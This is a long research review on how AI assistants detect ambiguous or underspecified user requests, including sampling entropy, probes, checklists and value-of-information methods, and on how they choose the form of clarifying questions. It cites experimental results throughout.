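The most obvious sign that a user has not yet formed a goal is a vague reply to a question or a draft. DiscoverLLM's trained models seem to use this sign. In one conversation, the user asked for a story about a corporate fugitive and was vaguely unhappy with the setting and technology of the first draft. Qwen without DiscoverLLM's training kept revising minor details, while the trained version offered three different directions, and the user recognised that they wanted a cyberpunk setting.

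Vagueness is an unusually reliable sign of an unformed goal in the simulator, because the rules make the user vague exactly when an intent is undiscovered. Real people are also vague when they are busy, or when they know what they dislike but lack the words for it. Some people with unformed goals will give a confident answer anyway, like the gamblers who named a price. A detector that relied on vagueness would wrongly flag some users and miss others, and none of these studies measures how many.

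None of them measures detection of unformed goals directly, either. DiscoverLLM's scores measure how much the user discovers, and *ACCORD*'s count how many preferences the final purchase or booking satisfies. A model could do well on both by always showing several options, whether or not the user had already decided. In the nearest thing to a control, Kim and colleagues tested the trained Llama with a simulated user who had a complete article in mind. Its final documents were closer to that article than the untrained model's, so the training didn't make it useless to people who know what they want. But they didn't report how often it offered such a user unnecessary alternatives.

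Researchers could get the missing figures from the same simulator by running each tree twice with the same opening request, once with every intent already discovered and once with only the most general ones. After each reply, they could ask the model whether the user had a settled goal. The answers would give a hit rate and a false alarm rate, and show how many turns a model needs to distinguish the two cases.

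The labels would be harder to get with real people. Researchers could have participants write down what they want before they start, but writing it down may lead them to form a goal. A second group that wrote nothing beforehand would help show how large that effect is.

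## Which detection methods reach which types

An assistant doesn't know in advance which type of gap a request contains, so a single detector for all six types would be much more useful than six separate ones. Whether a single detector is possible depends on how much a model's own uncertainty reveals about the user.

### One measure or several

The argument for a single detector is that every type of gap leaves the assistant uncertain about what the user wants. Two people named Sam, a missing time and an unmentioned dislike of early meetings each leave several possible versions of the request. If the assistant had a probability for each version, it could act when one was nearly certain and ask when several were likely, without identifying the type of gap. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes agents that work this way. A language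 model proposes interpretations of a question, and the agent assigns each a probability and updates it during the conversation. One variant, REIGN, rates a clarifying question by how much the answer would concentrate the probabilities, while another, REVOIR, rates it by how much the answer would improve the result.

The argument for separate checks is that the evidence of a gap may be in the request's words, the records or a tool's fields, or only in the user's head, and no measure based on probabilities can detect a possibility left out of them. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, also distinguishes uncertainty about which task the user has in mind from uncertainty due to missing input, although both affect the same probabilities for the model's next word.

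Both sides could accept the same account of an ideal assistant. They disagree about whether a real model's uncertainty is close enough to that ideal, which experiments can test.

### Asking the model

The simplest detector is to ask the model whether the request is ambiguous. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, did this with a version of GPT-3:

1. The prompt lists a few questions labelled ambiguous or not, then the new question and the words "This question is ambiguous:".
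2. The probability that the model's next word is "True" serves as the ambiguity score.
3. If the score is high, a second prompt makes the model write a clarifying question.
4. The model answers the original question with the help of the user's reply.

The CLAM paper tested its method on 200 trivia questions and a vague version of each. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" GPT-3 answered 34% of the 400 questions correctly on its own, 54% when it always asked for clarification, and 55% with CLAM. CLAM's advantage over always asking was that it asked far fewer needless questions. The published scores imply that it asked for clarification on roughly 7% of the clear questions.

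These vague questions are easy to spot because "she" has nobody to refer to. The same kind of prompt did far worse on AmbigQA and on SituatedQA, a set of questions that lack a time or place. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), three small models prompted this way were right 48–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

A model may also need to work through a problem before it can tell that something is missing. *QuestBench* (2025) mixed complete problems with ones that lacked a single fact, and told models to solve the complete ones and reply "not sure" to the others. On the planning problems, no model beat random labelling by more than 5%, and larger models weren't always better.

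A 2026 successor, Matsnev's *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report its confidence in its next action separately from its uncertainty about the request at every step. An agent may be unsure because a shop sells forty similar shirts or because the user never gave a size, and only the missing size calls for a question to the user. If the agent's uncertainty about the request passes a threshold, it must ask. The method was tested with five models, including GPT-5.1, on household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified. It raised F1 by an average of 73% over an agent that reported a single confidence score, and by 36% over one that also remembered its earlier scores.

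These gains are relative, and an agent that asked about every task would already have an F1 of 67% on such a mix. Part of the improvement may also come from the rule that forces a question, since in the tests on short questions models often recognised a gap without asking about it.

### Sampling and measuring the spread

Another approach avoids asking the model about ambiguity and looks at how much its responses vary. The assistant produces several responses to the same request, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups:

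H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of responses in each group, and the result is in bits. For text, a common way to group responses is to put two together if each implies the other, as *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains. Suppose an assistant plans the Friday request ten times, and its plans differ as follows:

| Part of the plan | Ten samples | Entropy | Would the user want a question? |
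|---|---|---|---|
| Which Sam | Five for each | 1 bit | Yes |
| New time | 9 a.m. every time | 0 bits | Yes, since they hate early meetings |
| Room | 3, 3, 2 and 2 among four equally good rooms | 1.97 bits | No |

For the two Sams, the entropy is −(0.5 × −1) − (0.5 × −1) = 1 bit. The time has only one group, so *p* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the entropy is 0. An assistant that asked whenever the entropy reached 1 bit would ask about Sam and the room but not about the time.

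Entropy measures the spread of the model's guesses, not the number of things the user could mean. If the model always picks the same default reading, entropy won't reveal the missing detail. Sampling more randomly might produce a few other readings, but it would also add variety to clear requests. Ten samples can also miss less likely readings. If a request could refer to either of two people named Sam and the model picks the second 10% of the time, all ten samples will name the first in about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰).

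Models can hold readings that sampling fails to bring out, so low variety doesn't prove that a model lacks the alternative. Hu, Shu and colleagues (2025) give a single illustration in *Ambiguity Resolution in Text-to-Structured Data Mapping*. They asked Llama 3.3 70B for two interpretations of a request to show all Spanish-speaking gate agents and pilots, and both had the same meaning. When they inserted a marker for a hidden word before "pilots", the model produced the two real readings, one in which the pilots must speak Spanish and one in which they needn't.

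### Comparing answers or comparing readings

Spread in a model's answers can also come from poor knowledge. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) tries to remove that part. The model first writes several clarified versions of the question and then answers each one. The ambiguity score is:

ambiguity = entropy of all the answers − average entropy of the answers to each version

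For "What is the capital of Georgia?", if a model always answers Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the state, the total entropy is 1 bit and the entropy within each version is 0, so the score is 1 bit. If the model hasn't learned the country's capital and gives Atlanta for both, the score falls to 0, although the question is just as ambiguous.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) that measuring ambiguity doesn't require answers to the clarified questions. They point out that answers can hide ambiguity but can also exaggerate it, because a model may respond differently to two wordings of the same reading. When they had different models answer the same clarified questions, smaller models made the ambiguity scores on AmbigQA up to 4.2 points less accurate. Their method groups the clarified questions by meaning, has a model estimate how likely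 each reading is, and takes the entropy of those estimates.

The table shows AUROC results with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AUROC is the percent chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing gives 50.

| Method | Short questions (AmbigQA) | Questions about images | Database requests (AMBROSIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | 66.7 | 51.7 | 58.2 |
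| Compare answers | 72.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| Compare readings | 71.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 |

Comparing readings also used fewer output tokens, averaging 196 per database request against 5,073 for comparing answers. But its accuracy was modest, averaging 63.3 across all models and datasets, against 60.9 for the best method that compares answers. At that level, it would rank an ambiguous request above a clear one less than two times in three.

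Comparing readings can also flag differences that don't matter. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the world's tallest building, which may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. They count the question as ambiguous because the difference could matter later in the conversation, but flagging it would be a false alarm for a user who wants only a name.

*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) presents ShaQ, a method that divides entropy among the phrases of a request to show where the ambiguity is. It uses a formula from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The sum of these shares separated ambiguous from clear questions better than the methods it was compared with. An assistant could use the shares to ask about "Sam" instead of the whole request, but they can't locate an unstated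 preference because no phrase in the request corresponds to it.

### Sixteen measures of uncertainty

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of single measures. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions: a clear one with a single answer, one that accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one with essential context removed. Five models answered the questions, and the researchers computed 16 measures of uncertainty.

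Each measure was scored by first discarding the answers it ranked as most uncertain, then checking how much the rest improved. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. On questions without context, an answer counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification.

| Measure | Clear questions only | Several valid answers | Clear and ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
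| Entropy of grouped answers | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

All 16 measures did worse once the questions went beyond simple gaps in knowledge. Questions with several valid answers and ambiguous questions caused opposite errors. When several answers are valid, as in the choice between four good rooms, a model's samples vary even though any answer will do. On ambiguous questions, a model tends to settle on one reading and look confident.

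This is good evidence against using one confidence score for everything that can go wrong with an answer. It is weaker evidence against using one detector for all types of underspecification, because nearly all the ambiguous questions had the same kind of gap: a vague expression in place of a specific name. A supporter of the single measure could also reply that these scores measure uncertainty about the answer, whereas REVOIR's probabilities are about the user's intent.

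### Rewriting the request

Sampling needs many responses, but a model can instead compare the request with one clearer version of it. In *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) had a model add whatever details a question seemed to need. For example, it turned "How many pages in a brave new world?" into a question about the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book.

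The model then computes how uncertain it is about each token of a question, given the tokens before it, and averages the results. The difference between the two versions is the *information gain*:

information gain = average entropy of the original − average entropy of the rewrite

For example, if the averages were 3.1 and 2.4, the gain would be 0.7, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the question. A clear question should need no additions, so its gain should be close to zero.

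Kim and colleagues used this score mainly to choose training examples. Small models trained on questions with a high gain became better at asking about ambiguous ones. On four test sets, Llama 2 7B's F1 was 3.5–3.8 points higher than when it was trained on ambiguous questions picked at random. The gain worked much less well as a detector. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it classified 54–62% of questions correctly, only slightly better than asking the model.

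One likely reason is that the average depends on more than ambiguity. Each added detail gives the model more context for predicting the next word, so a longer question may score lower even if the details are pointless. The method also has the same limitation as sampling. A model that always defaults to 9 a.m. might add "to 9 a.m." to the Friday request, and the score might rise, but it wouldn't show that the user hates early meetings. If the model leaves out the time, the score won't change.

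### Reading the model's internal states

As a model reads a request, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. A *probe* is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, that converts a weighted sum of these numbers into the probability that the request is ambiguous. It doesn't require sampling answers from the model, and it could in principle detect ambiguity that is encoded in the numbers but never mentioned in the model's answers.

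Zhang and colleagues compared probes with the two earlier methods on the same questions, half of which were ambiguous. The table shows accuracy averaged over their three models.

| Method | AmbigQA | SituatedQA (missing time or place) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model, as in CLAM | 54% | 52% |
| Information gain from rewriting | 57% | 60% |
| Probe using one to three numbers | 90% | 94% |
| Probe using the whole layer | 93% | 96% |

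The probes' lead is very large, but the comparison favours them. They were trained on 800 labelled questions from the same dataset, and the clear questions were more detailed rewrites of ambiguous ones. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" had a clear counterpart ending "in Russia". A probe could therefore do well just by detecting length or extra detail. In a test for false alarms on 1,000 mostly clear trivia questions, the smallest probes labelled 89–99% of them clear. But trivia questions also tend to be detailed, so this test doesn't rule out that the probes were detecting only length or detail.

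Hu and colleagues detected ambiguity in database requests using a model's internal states. They had the model write two readings of each request, then measured how much the concepts active inside it differed between the request and its readings, treating large differences as a sign of ambiguity. This classified 86% of requests correctly, compared with 70–78% when using ordinary numerical representations of the sentences. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same data they tested on, and their examples of clear requests were readings written by the model.

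In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of whether probes generalise. They trained probes on six open models to detect questions that a model can't answer because a maths problem lacks a quantity, a passage lacks the answer, or nobody knows the answer. On the maths and passage questions, the probes scored 44–72 AUROC points higher than a classifier that used only the words of the question, so the models' internal states contain information that word choice alone doesn't.

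Probes trained on one set of maths problems scored 77–97 on another, and those trained on one set of passages scored 77–90 on other passages. Probes trained on maths and tested on passages, or the reverse, scored 17–94, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A score of 17 means the probe usually ranked the two kinds of question the wrong way round. The researchers couldn't establish whether models represent questions that nobody can answer separately from questions with missing information, because the apparent separation weakened when they removed word cues or changed the layer.

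Thresholds transferred even worse than rankings. For two models, the researchers trained a probe on other kinds of question and flagged anything it rated above 50%. It flagged 94–99% of the maths problems and none of the questions in one passage dataset, although half of each set was unanswerable. Within most of the datasets, it still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones more often than chance. The same score can therefore help detect several kinds of gap but need a different cutoff for each, so choosing the cutoff requires first identifying the kind of request.

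Kamiński and colleagues also built 423 conversations in which the user reveals one requirement per message. Probes trained on single questions usually indicated that the model had enough information one or two messages before it did. Probes trained on the conversations did much better, but no better than a classifier that used only the user's words.

Different types of underspecification may also produce different internal states in a model. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small models on text with invented words. An ambiguous word replaced both "marmelade" and "structure", and a vague word replaced both "mango" and "papaya". In context, the models' internal states separated the two meanings of the ambiguous word, but the vague word kept a general meaning that covered both fruits. The models were tiny and the context usually settled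 the meaning, so this only hints that vague and ambiguous words need different probes.

### Comparing the request with a list

A checklist starts from what the task needs, whereas all the methods so far start from what a model does with the request. A checklist for moving a meeting might contain the event, the new time, the room, the hours the user prefers and anyone who mustn't see the attachments. The assistant marks each item as known or unknown, then looks up or asks about the unknown ones.

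Listing the facts a task needs and checking for blanks extends the empty-field check on tool calls to facts for which the tool has no field. It can also catch a missing fact that sampling misses because every sample fills it in the same way. For example, all ten samples may give 9 a.m. while "preferred hours" is still blank on the list.

Several recent systems contain such lists:

- *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026) gives each type of business question mandatory and optional items. "What is the forecast?" needs a product, a site and a date.
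- *PA-CoT* (2026), a design for nutrition advice, works out which parts of a user's profile matter for each request and asks about the empty ones. For a 16-year-old who wants to lose weight, these are height, activity and daily calories.
- *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives the model that grades an assistant a list of points to settle before a final answer. A point counts as settled only if the user has stated or confirmed it.

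The last rule stops an assistant from filling a gap with a value it made up, which the empty-field check can't prevent. There seem to be no published hit and false alarm rates for checklists used as detectors. The first system uses its lists to write test questions, the third uses them for grading, and *PA-CoT* left its checking step out of the evaluation because its test profiles were fixed. The nearest evidence comes from *iPrefBench*, where an instruction to look for gaps before starting greatly increased the number of useful questions but also produced many unnecessary ones.

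Lists can cause false alarms, since every item is a possible question and many won't matter for a given request. A company can write a list for its twenty most common requests, but for an unusual request a model would have to write its own, and it might leave out the things it tends to overlook.

### What a shared measure could do

REVOIR's approach corrects one of the faults of plain entropy. It values a question by its effect on the result:

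value of asking = expected result after the answer − expected result of the best action now

Suppose a good result is worth 1 and a bad one 0. If the user is equally likely to mean either of two Sams, acting now is worth 0.5 on average and asking first is worth 1, so the question is worth 0.5. If four rooms are equally good, acting now and asking first are both worth 1, so the question is worth nothing, even though the entropy was nearly 2 bits.

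The early meeting remains a problem, because the value of asking is also zero if the assistant is certain that 9 a.m. is fine. Suppose a checklist prompts it to consider the user's preferred hours, and it estimates a 30% chance that the user would hate its best guess. With that possibility included, the same formula gives a value of 0.7 for acting now, so asking is worth 0.3.

These results suggest that one measure can show whether a question is worth asking for any type, but that finding the possibilities requires different searches. Word meanings come from the model's knowledge, people and files from the records, and missing values and preferences from a list or the user's history. The evidence that a single detector can do both jobs is weak. None of these experiments tested one detector on all six types, and the probes did not transfer reliably even between two kinds of missing information.

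In the table below, "tested" means that at least one experiment provides evidence about that combination of method and type, sometimes from a dataset that mixes types. "Reasoned" means that the entry follows from how the method works.

| Type | Ask the model | Sample and group | Rewrite and compare | Internal states | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical ambiguity | Partly (tested) | Partly (tested) | Weakly (tested) | Well on short questions, perhaps from surface cues (tested) | Poorly, since the word fills its place on the list (reasoned) |
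| Referential ambiguity | Yes, but often with many false alarms (tested) | Partly (tested) | Only if the model knows the candidates (reasoned) | Only if the model knows the candidates (reasoned) | Only if the list requires a unique match (reasoned) |
| Missing task detail | Partly, and poorly in planning (tested) | Only if the guesses differ (reasoned) | Weakly (tested) | Well within one kind of task (tested) | Yes, if listed (reasoned) |
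| Unstated restriction | Only with a clue in the records (reasoned) | No, if every sample breaks it (reasoned) | Unlikely (reasoned) | Only with a clue in the records (reasoned) | Yes, if the list covers access (reasoned) |
| Unstated preference | Partly, with many false alarms (tested) | No, if the default is strong (reasoned) | No, if the default is strong (reasoned) | Unlikely without a clue (reasoned) | Yes, if listed (reasoned) |
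| Unformed goal | Little help (tested on preferences that an option brings up) | Can't tell it from an unstated preference (reasoned) | Can't tell it from an unstated preference (reasoned) | Unknown | Finds the blank, but not whether the user could fill it (reasoned) |

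## How the question should change with the type

After finding a gap, an assistant still has to ask a question the user can answer. A user who means one of two Sams can say which one, but a user who hasn't decided what the review is for can't yet answer a question about its purpose. The table gives a form of question for each type, using the example of a request to move Friday's review with Sam and send him the report.

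| Type | Form | Example | Experimental support for the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical ambiguity | Either-or | "The code review or the performance review?" | Some, from choosing between readings of a program |
| Referential ambiguity | Either-or, or yes-or-no | "Sam Lee or Sam Ortiz?" | Some, from simulated robots |
| Missing task detail | Direct request | "What time should I move it to?" | Indirect, from bug reports |
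| Unstated restriction | Request for permission | "The report lists everyone's salaries. May I send it to Sam?" | None found |
| Unstated preference | A few contrasting options | "8:30, to get it out of the way, or 2:00, to keep your morning free?" | Users like it, but no good comparison with open questions |
| Unformed goal | Drafts or examples | "Here are two possible agendas. Is either close?" | Mostly from simulated users |

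### Picking one of several candidates

The evidence for closed questions is strongest for descriptions that fit several objects. In *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot searched for one particular object, such as a cabinet, among several of the same kind. It could question a simulated user that had a picture of the target. The table shows results for one of three test sets, and the methods ranked the same way by success on the other two.

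| How the robot asked | Found the target | Questions | Total length of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions about each candidate as it came up | 10.5% | 1.2 | 110 tokens |
| Open questions, after collecting several candidates | 17.5% | 4.1 | 460 tokens |
| Yes-or-no questions about a feature that only some candidates have | 23.7% | 2.2 | 4 tokens |

The third method also compares the candidates with each other, so the yes-or-no form may not be what raised the success rate. A robot that noticed only some cabinets were metal could just as well ask "What is it made of?" Yes-or-no questions more clearly shorten replies, and people in a separate study preferred them. People also preferred getting all the questions after the search to being interrupted during it. For the Friday request, this suggests finding every Sam in the contact list before asking about any of them.

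*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested multiple-choice questions on programs with several possible readings. In one example, a user provides a photo in which every face except Alice's is blurred. The program might be meant to blur everyone but Alice, or everyone who isn't smiling. Eighteen computer science students correctly answered 88.5% of multiple-choice questions about a program's intended behaviour, but gave the right output for a specific example 64.1% of the time. Neither condition used open questions, but the result suggests that people make fewer mistakes when they choose an answer than when they produce one.

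Barnaby and colleagues require that every candidate program fit exactly one of the options. "Sam Lee or Sam Ortiz?" breaks this rule if the user means a Sam who isn't in the contact list. Adding "or someone else?" fixes the problem and makes the question only slightly longer.

### Asking for something the user knows

A meeting time has too many possible values to list, so the assistant has to ask for it directly. This works only if the user knows the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) accounted for this limit when training a model to ask about bug reports.

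They first sorted the information missing from 112 poorly specified reports into six categories, including error information, expected behaviour and software version. GPT-5 then rewrote complete reports to remove one to three of these categories. Across 700 cases, the removals cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, had the strongest link with success, followed by details of how to write the fix. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so this order is tentative.

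In the study, a question counted as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, an exact value, a small piece of information, or the result of a step the user could carry out. "Which Python version?" is answerable in this sense, unlike "What is the optimal version?" These tendencies, though modest, support asking directly for missing values.

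The researchers then trained Qwen3 8B with a reward that averaged four scores:

- the share of questions that the shortened report didn't already answer
- the share that weren't generic or repetitive
- the share that were answerable
- the average importance of the categories the questions asked about

If more than half the questions failed either of the first two tests, the later scores were zero. The trained model, CLARITI, asked all its questions before the coding agent started work, and GPT-5 answered them from the complete report. The table shows results on 250 reports.

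| Who asked | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Answerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI, trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI, trained without the importance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Nobody, with the complete report | 41.6% | – | – |

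CLARITI solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, so its main advantage was asking about two-fifths fewer questions. Error information was the subject of 26% of its questions, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

Success fell to 24.4% when Vijayvargiya and colleagues left answerability out of the reward, and they conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent. But the share of answerable questions fell by only three percentage points, and GPT-5 nano solved more tasks with the same share, so the change in reward must have affected the questions in some other way too.

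The study included no human users, so we can learn little from it about real users who don't know an answer. A complete bug report is only a rough guide to what its writer knows. One of the paper's examples of an answerable request is to run a test command and share the output. A user could easily do that, but if they hadn't done it before writing the report, the scoring would treat the question as unanswerable. A less experienced user might also not understand a question that the report's writer could answer.

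On one report, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, and CLARITI asked no questions at all. Not asking spares the user a pointless question, but the information is still missing. An assistant can sometimes do better by looking for it elsewhere. For instance, if the user doesn't know when Sam is free, Sam's calendar may show it.

### Permission, options and drafts

No experiments seem to have compared ways to ask for permission. The nearest guidance is in OpenAI's rules for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) quotes. They suggest replacing a trivial question with an assumption the user can correct, but taking more care when a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with a text sent to the wrong person. A mistake in emailing salary figures would clearly be hard to reverse. The wording of the question probably matters too. "May I send Sam the report?" sounds like a formality, since the user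 has just asked for that. Mentioning the salaries tells the user why the assistant is asking.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested questions about preferences that offered two contrasting options, each with a benefit and a downside. In the study, 180 people received advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two of these questions, such as whether to install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. They were more satisfied than the people who got no questions, and they accepted 76% of correct recommendations unchanged, compared with 61%.

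However, the questions also made people less careful. Participants who answered them averaged 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52% of recommendations that broke a stated requirement, compared with 39% for the others. One such recommendation was a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one. People accepted 60% of faults in parts of the decision they had answered a question about, compared with 43% in parts they hadn't. By the same logic, a user who has just chosen between 8:30 and 2:00 may be less likely to notice that the assistant booked the wrong day.

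Zheng and colleagues didn't compare options with open questions, and the nearest comparison comes from search. Tang and colleagues simulated users who either replied to a question in their own words or picked one of five rewritten queries. Free replies led to better results on all three test collections. But the simulated users had a written description of what they wanted and could include as much of it as they liked in a reply. People often volunteer less, as the human operators in the planning experiment did.

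Drafts have even less direct support. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long project, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. Based on what the participants wanted from an AI collaborator, the paper proposes that assistants produce rough drafts to help users discover what the outcome should be. The participants only wrote instructions, so the study didn't test this proposal. DiscoverLLM's support for concrete options comes mainly from simulated users.

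A draft can also steer the user. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners wrote descriptions of what happens in videos, some with the help of AI drafts. Sixteen called the drafts a useful starting point, but four said poor drafts could take more work than starting from scratch, and one preferred to work without them to avoid bias. When the user's goal is unformed, two rough agendas may therefore be safer than one polished one, because they show the user that there is still a choice.

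### How human experts choose a question

People who answer questions for a living already adapt their approach to the problem. Freeman, Ruparel and Vardoulakis (2025), in *Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe*, interviewed 26 of them, including doctors, nurses, lawyers and librarians, and found three common strategies:

- *Zoom in* when a question is too broad. When guests ask for the best restaurant in Las Vegas, a hotel concierge asks what kind of food they want. She doesn't start with their budget, because that would rule out fewer restaurants.
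- *Zoom out* when a question is too narrow. A patient with a high white blood cell count asked whether it could be lymphoma, and the doctor explained the more likely causes.
- *Reframe* when a question hides the real need. A patient asked "Will I need insulin forever?" The nurse asked what lay behind the question and learned that the patient was worried about losing access to a weight-loss drug.

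When a request is missing details or preferences, it makes sense to zoom in and ask about them. Reframing is more suitable when the purpose of the request is unclear. Zooming out often means giving the user information instead of asking for it.

A travel agent in the study also used contrasting options. She found that clients don't like to state a budget, so she suggests a cheaper destination, such as Mexico, and a luxury one, such as the Caribbean, and adjusts her suggestions to their reactions. Options can therefore help when someone would rather not state a preference, as well as when they find it hard to put into words.

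These accounts come from experts describing their own work. Freeman and colleagues didn't measure whether the strategies led to better answers, and they call the study preliminary.

### Naming the type before writing the question

Tang and colleagues' method, AT-CoT, has a language model do something similar. The name stands for "ambiguity type" and "chain of thought", the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. The model first decides which of three types apply to a search query, then writes its clarifying questions:

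- *Semantic*: a word or name has several meanings.
- *Specify*: the query is clear but too broad.
- *Generalize*: the query is too narrow, and a broader one may fit the user's need better.

For "mirror effect in small room", the method chose "specify" and "generalize". It asked whether the user wanted to know about mirror placement and whether they wanted tips on small-room interior design.

The researchers compared four prompts on one small model, Llama 3 8B. Higher scores mean the model's best question was closer in meaning to one written by a person. Qulac and ClariQ contain search queries, and RaoCQ contains posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

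| What the prompt contains | Qulac | ClariQ | RaoCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to ask a clarifying question | 77.9 | 79.3 | 60.0 |
| The same, plus definitions of the three types | 77.0 | 78.8 | 59.9 |
| An instruction to reason first, with no types | 79.2 | 80.0 | 60.5 |
| An instruction to reason about the types first (AT-CoT) | 80.6 | 82.0 | 62.4 |

Definitions alone didn't help. Ordinary reasoning raised scores by 0.5–1.3 points, and reasoning about the types added another 1.4–2.0, so the gain doesn't come only from having the model reason before it asks.

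The gain may still not come from choosing the right type. Every prompt produced several questions for each query, and only the best match counted towards the score. A model that has considered several types will probably write more varied questions, which are more likely to include a close match even if the labels are wrong.

The search results fit this explanation. When the simulated user picked from five rewritten queries, AT-CoT was significantly better than ordinary reasoning in five of nine comparisons. When the model asked a single question per turn, where variety couldn't help, AT-CoT was significantly better in only one of nine.

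The choice of prompt also affected retrieval much less than asking a question at all. On one collection of web searches, the quality of the top ten results, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.123 with no clarification. One question raised it to 0.232 with the plain prompt, 0.238 with ordinary reasoning and 0.244 with AT-CoT. After three questions, it was 0.213 with AT-CoT and 0.216 with ordinary reasoning.

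A better test would have the model reason for just as long about a randomly chosen type. If the questions were equally good, the label would be contributing little to their quality. Even if they were worse, we would learn little about the pairings in the first table, because AT-CoT's types determine what a question is about, not its form. For example, all five of its questions about the mirror query can be answered with yes or no.

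### The case for one general question

Choosing a question form for each type is awkward when a request mixes types. The Friday request could prompt six questions in six forms, which would take longer to answer than moving the meeting by hand. Freeman and colleagues' experts handled this by changing strategy during a conversation. Someone who asks how to get good skin might first be asked "What don't you like about your skin?" and then, if the answer is sun spots, whether they want to fade them over time or cover them with make-up. A single label for the whole request would account for only one of these two questions.

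*First Ask Then Answer* (2025) doesn't use labels. A single prompt tells the model to identify any missing key information and ask for it, which typically produces a range of questions, including ones about the user's background, constraints and preferences. But asking for everything at once can overload people. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) notes that laypeople find it harder to answer concisely when one question combines two. In one of Vijayvargiya and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 nano asked about a user's commands, build files and custom scripts in a single question.

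An assistant that mislabels a gap can also ask the wrong question, though some mistakes matter more than others. If it treats the two Sams as a missing detail and asks "Who should I send it to?", the user can still answer. If it treats the salary figures as a matter of preference and asks "The full report or a summary?", it implies that sending the report is fine. If it treats an unformed goal as a settled preference and asks the user to state it, the user may invent an answer. None of these studies measures how often models mislabel a gap or what happens when they do.

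An assistant can ask a general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" without labeling the type of underspecification, and the answer can reveal a restriction or preference that the assistant hasn't thought of. Specific questions can easily fail to address what is missing, as they often did in *PersonaCUABench*.

Many experiments can't show whether general questions work as well as specific ones, because their rules reject general questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe "Can you provide more details?" as easy for users to answer, but they score all such questions as unanswerable. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), the simulated user replies "irrelevant" to any question that doesn't resemble the expected one. By contrast, in *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of agents that build software for a client, the simulated client answers broad questions and also confirms or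 corrects the agent's proposed readings.

The weakness of general questions is that they leave the user to find the gap. Someone who has forgotten that the report contains salaries will probably answer "No, that's everything." A sensible compromise is for the assistant to ask specifically about the gaps it has found, then ask one general question in case there are others. Researchers could test this by giving real users the same requests with a matched, mismatched or general question, and comparing how often the reply contains the missing information.
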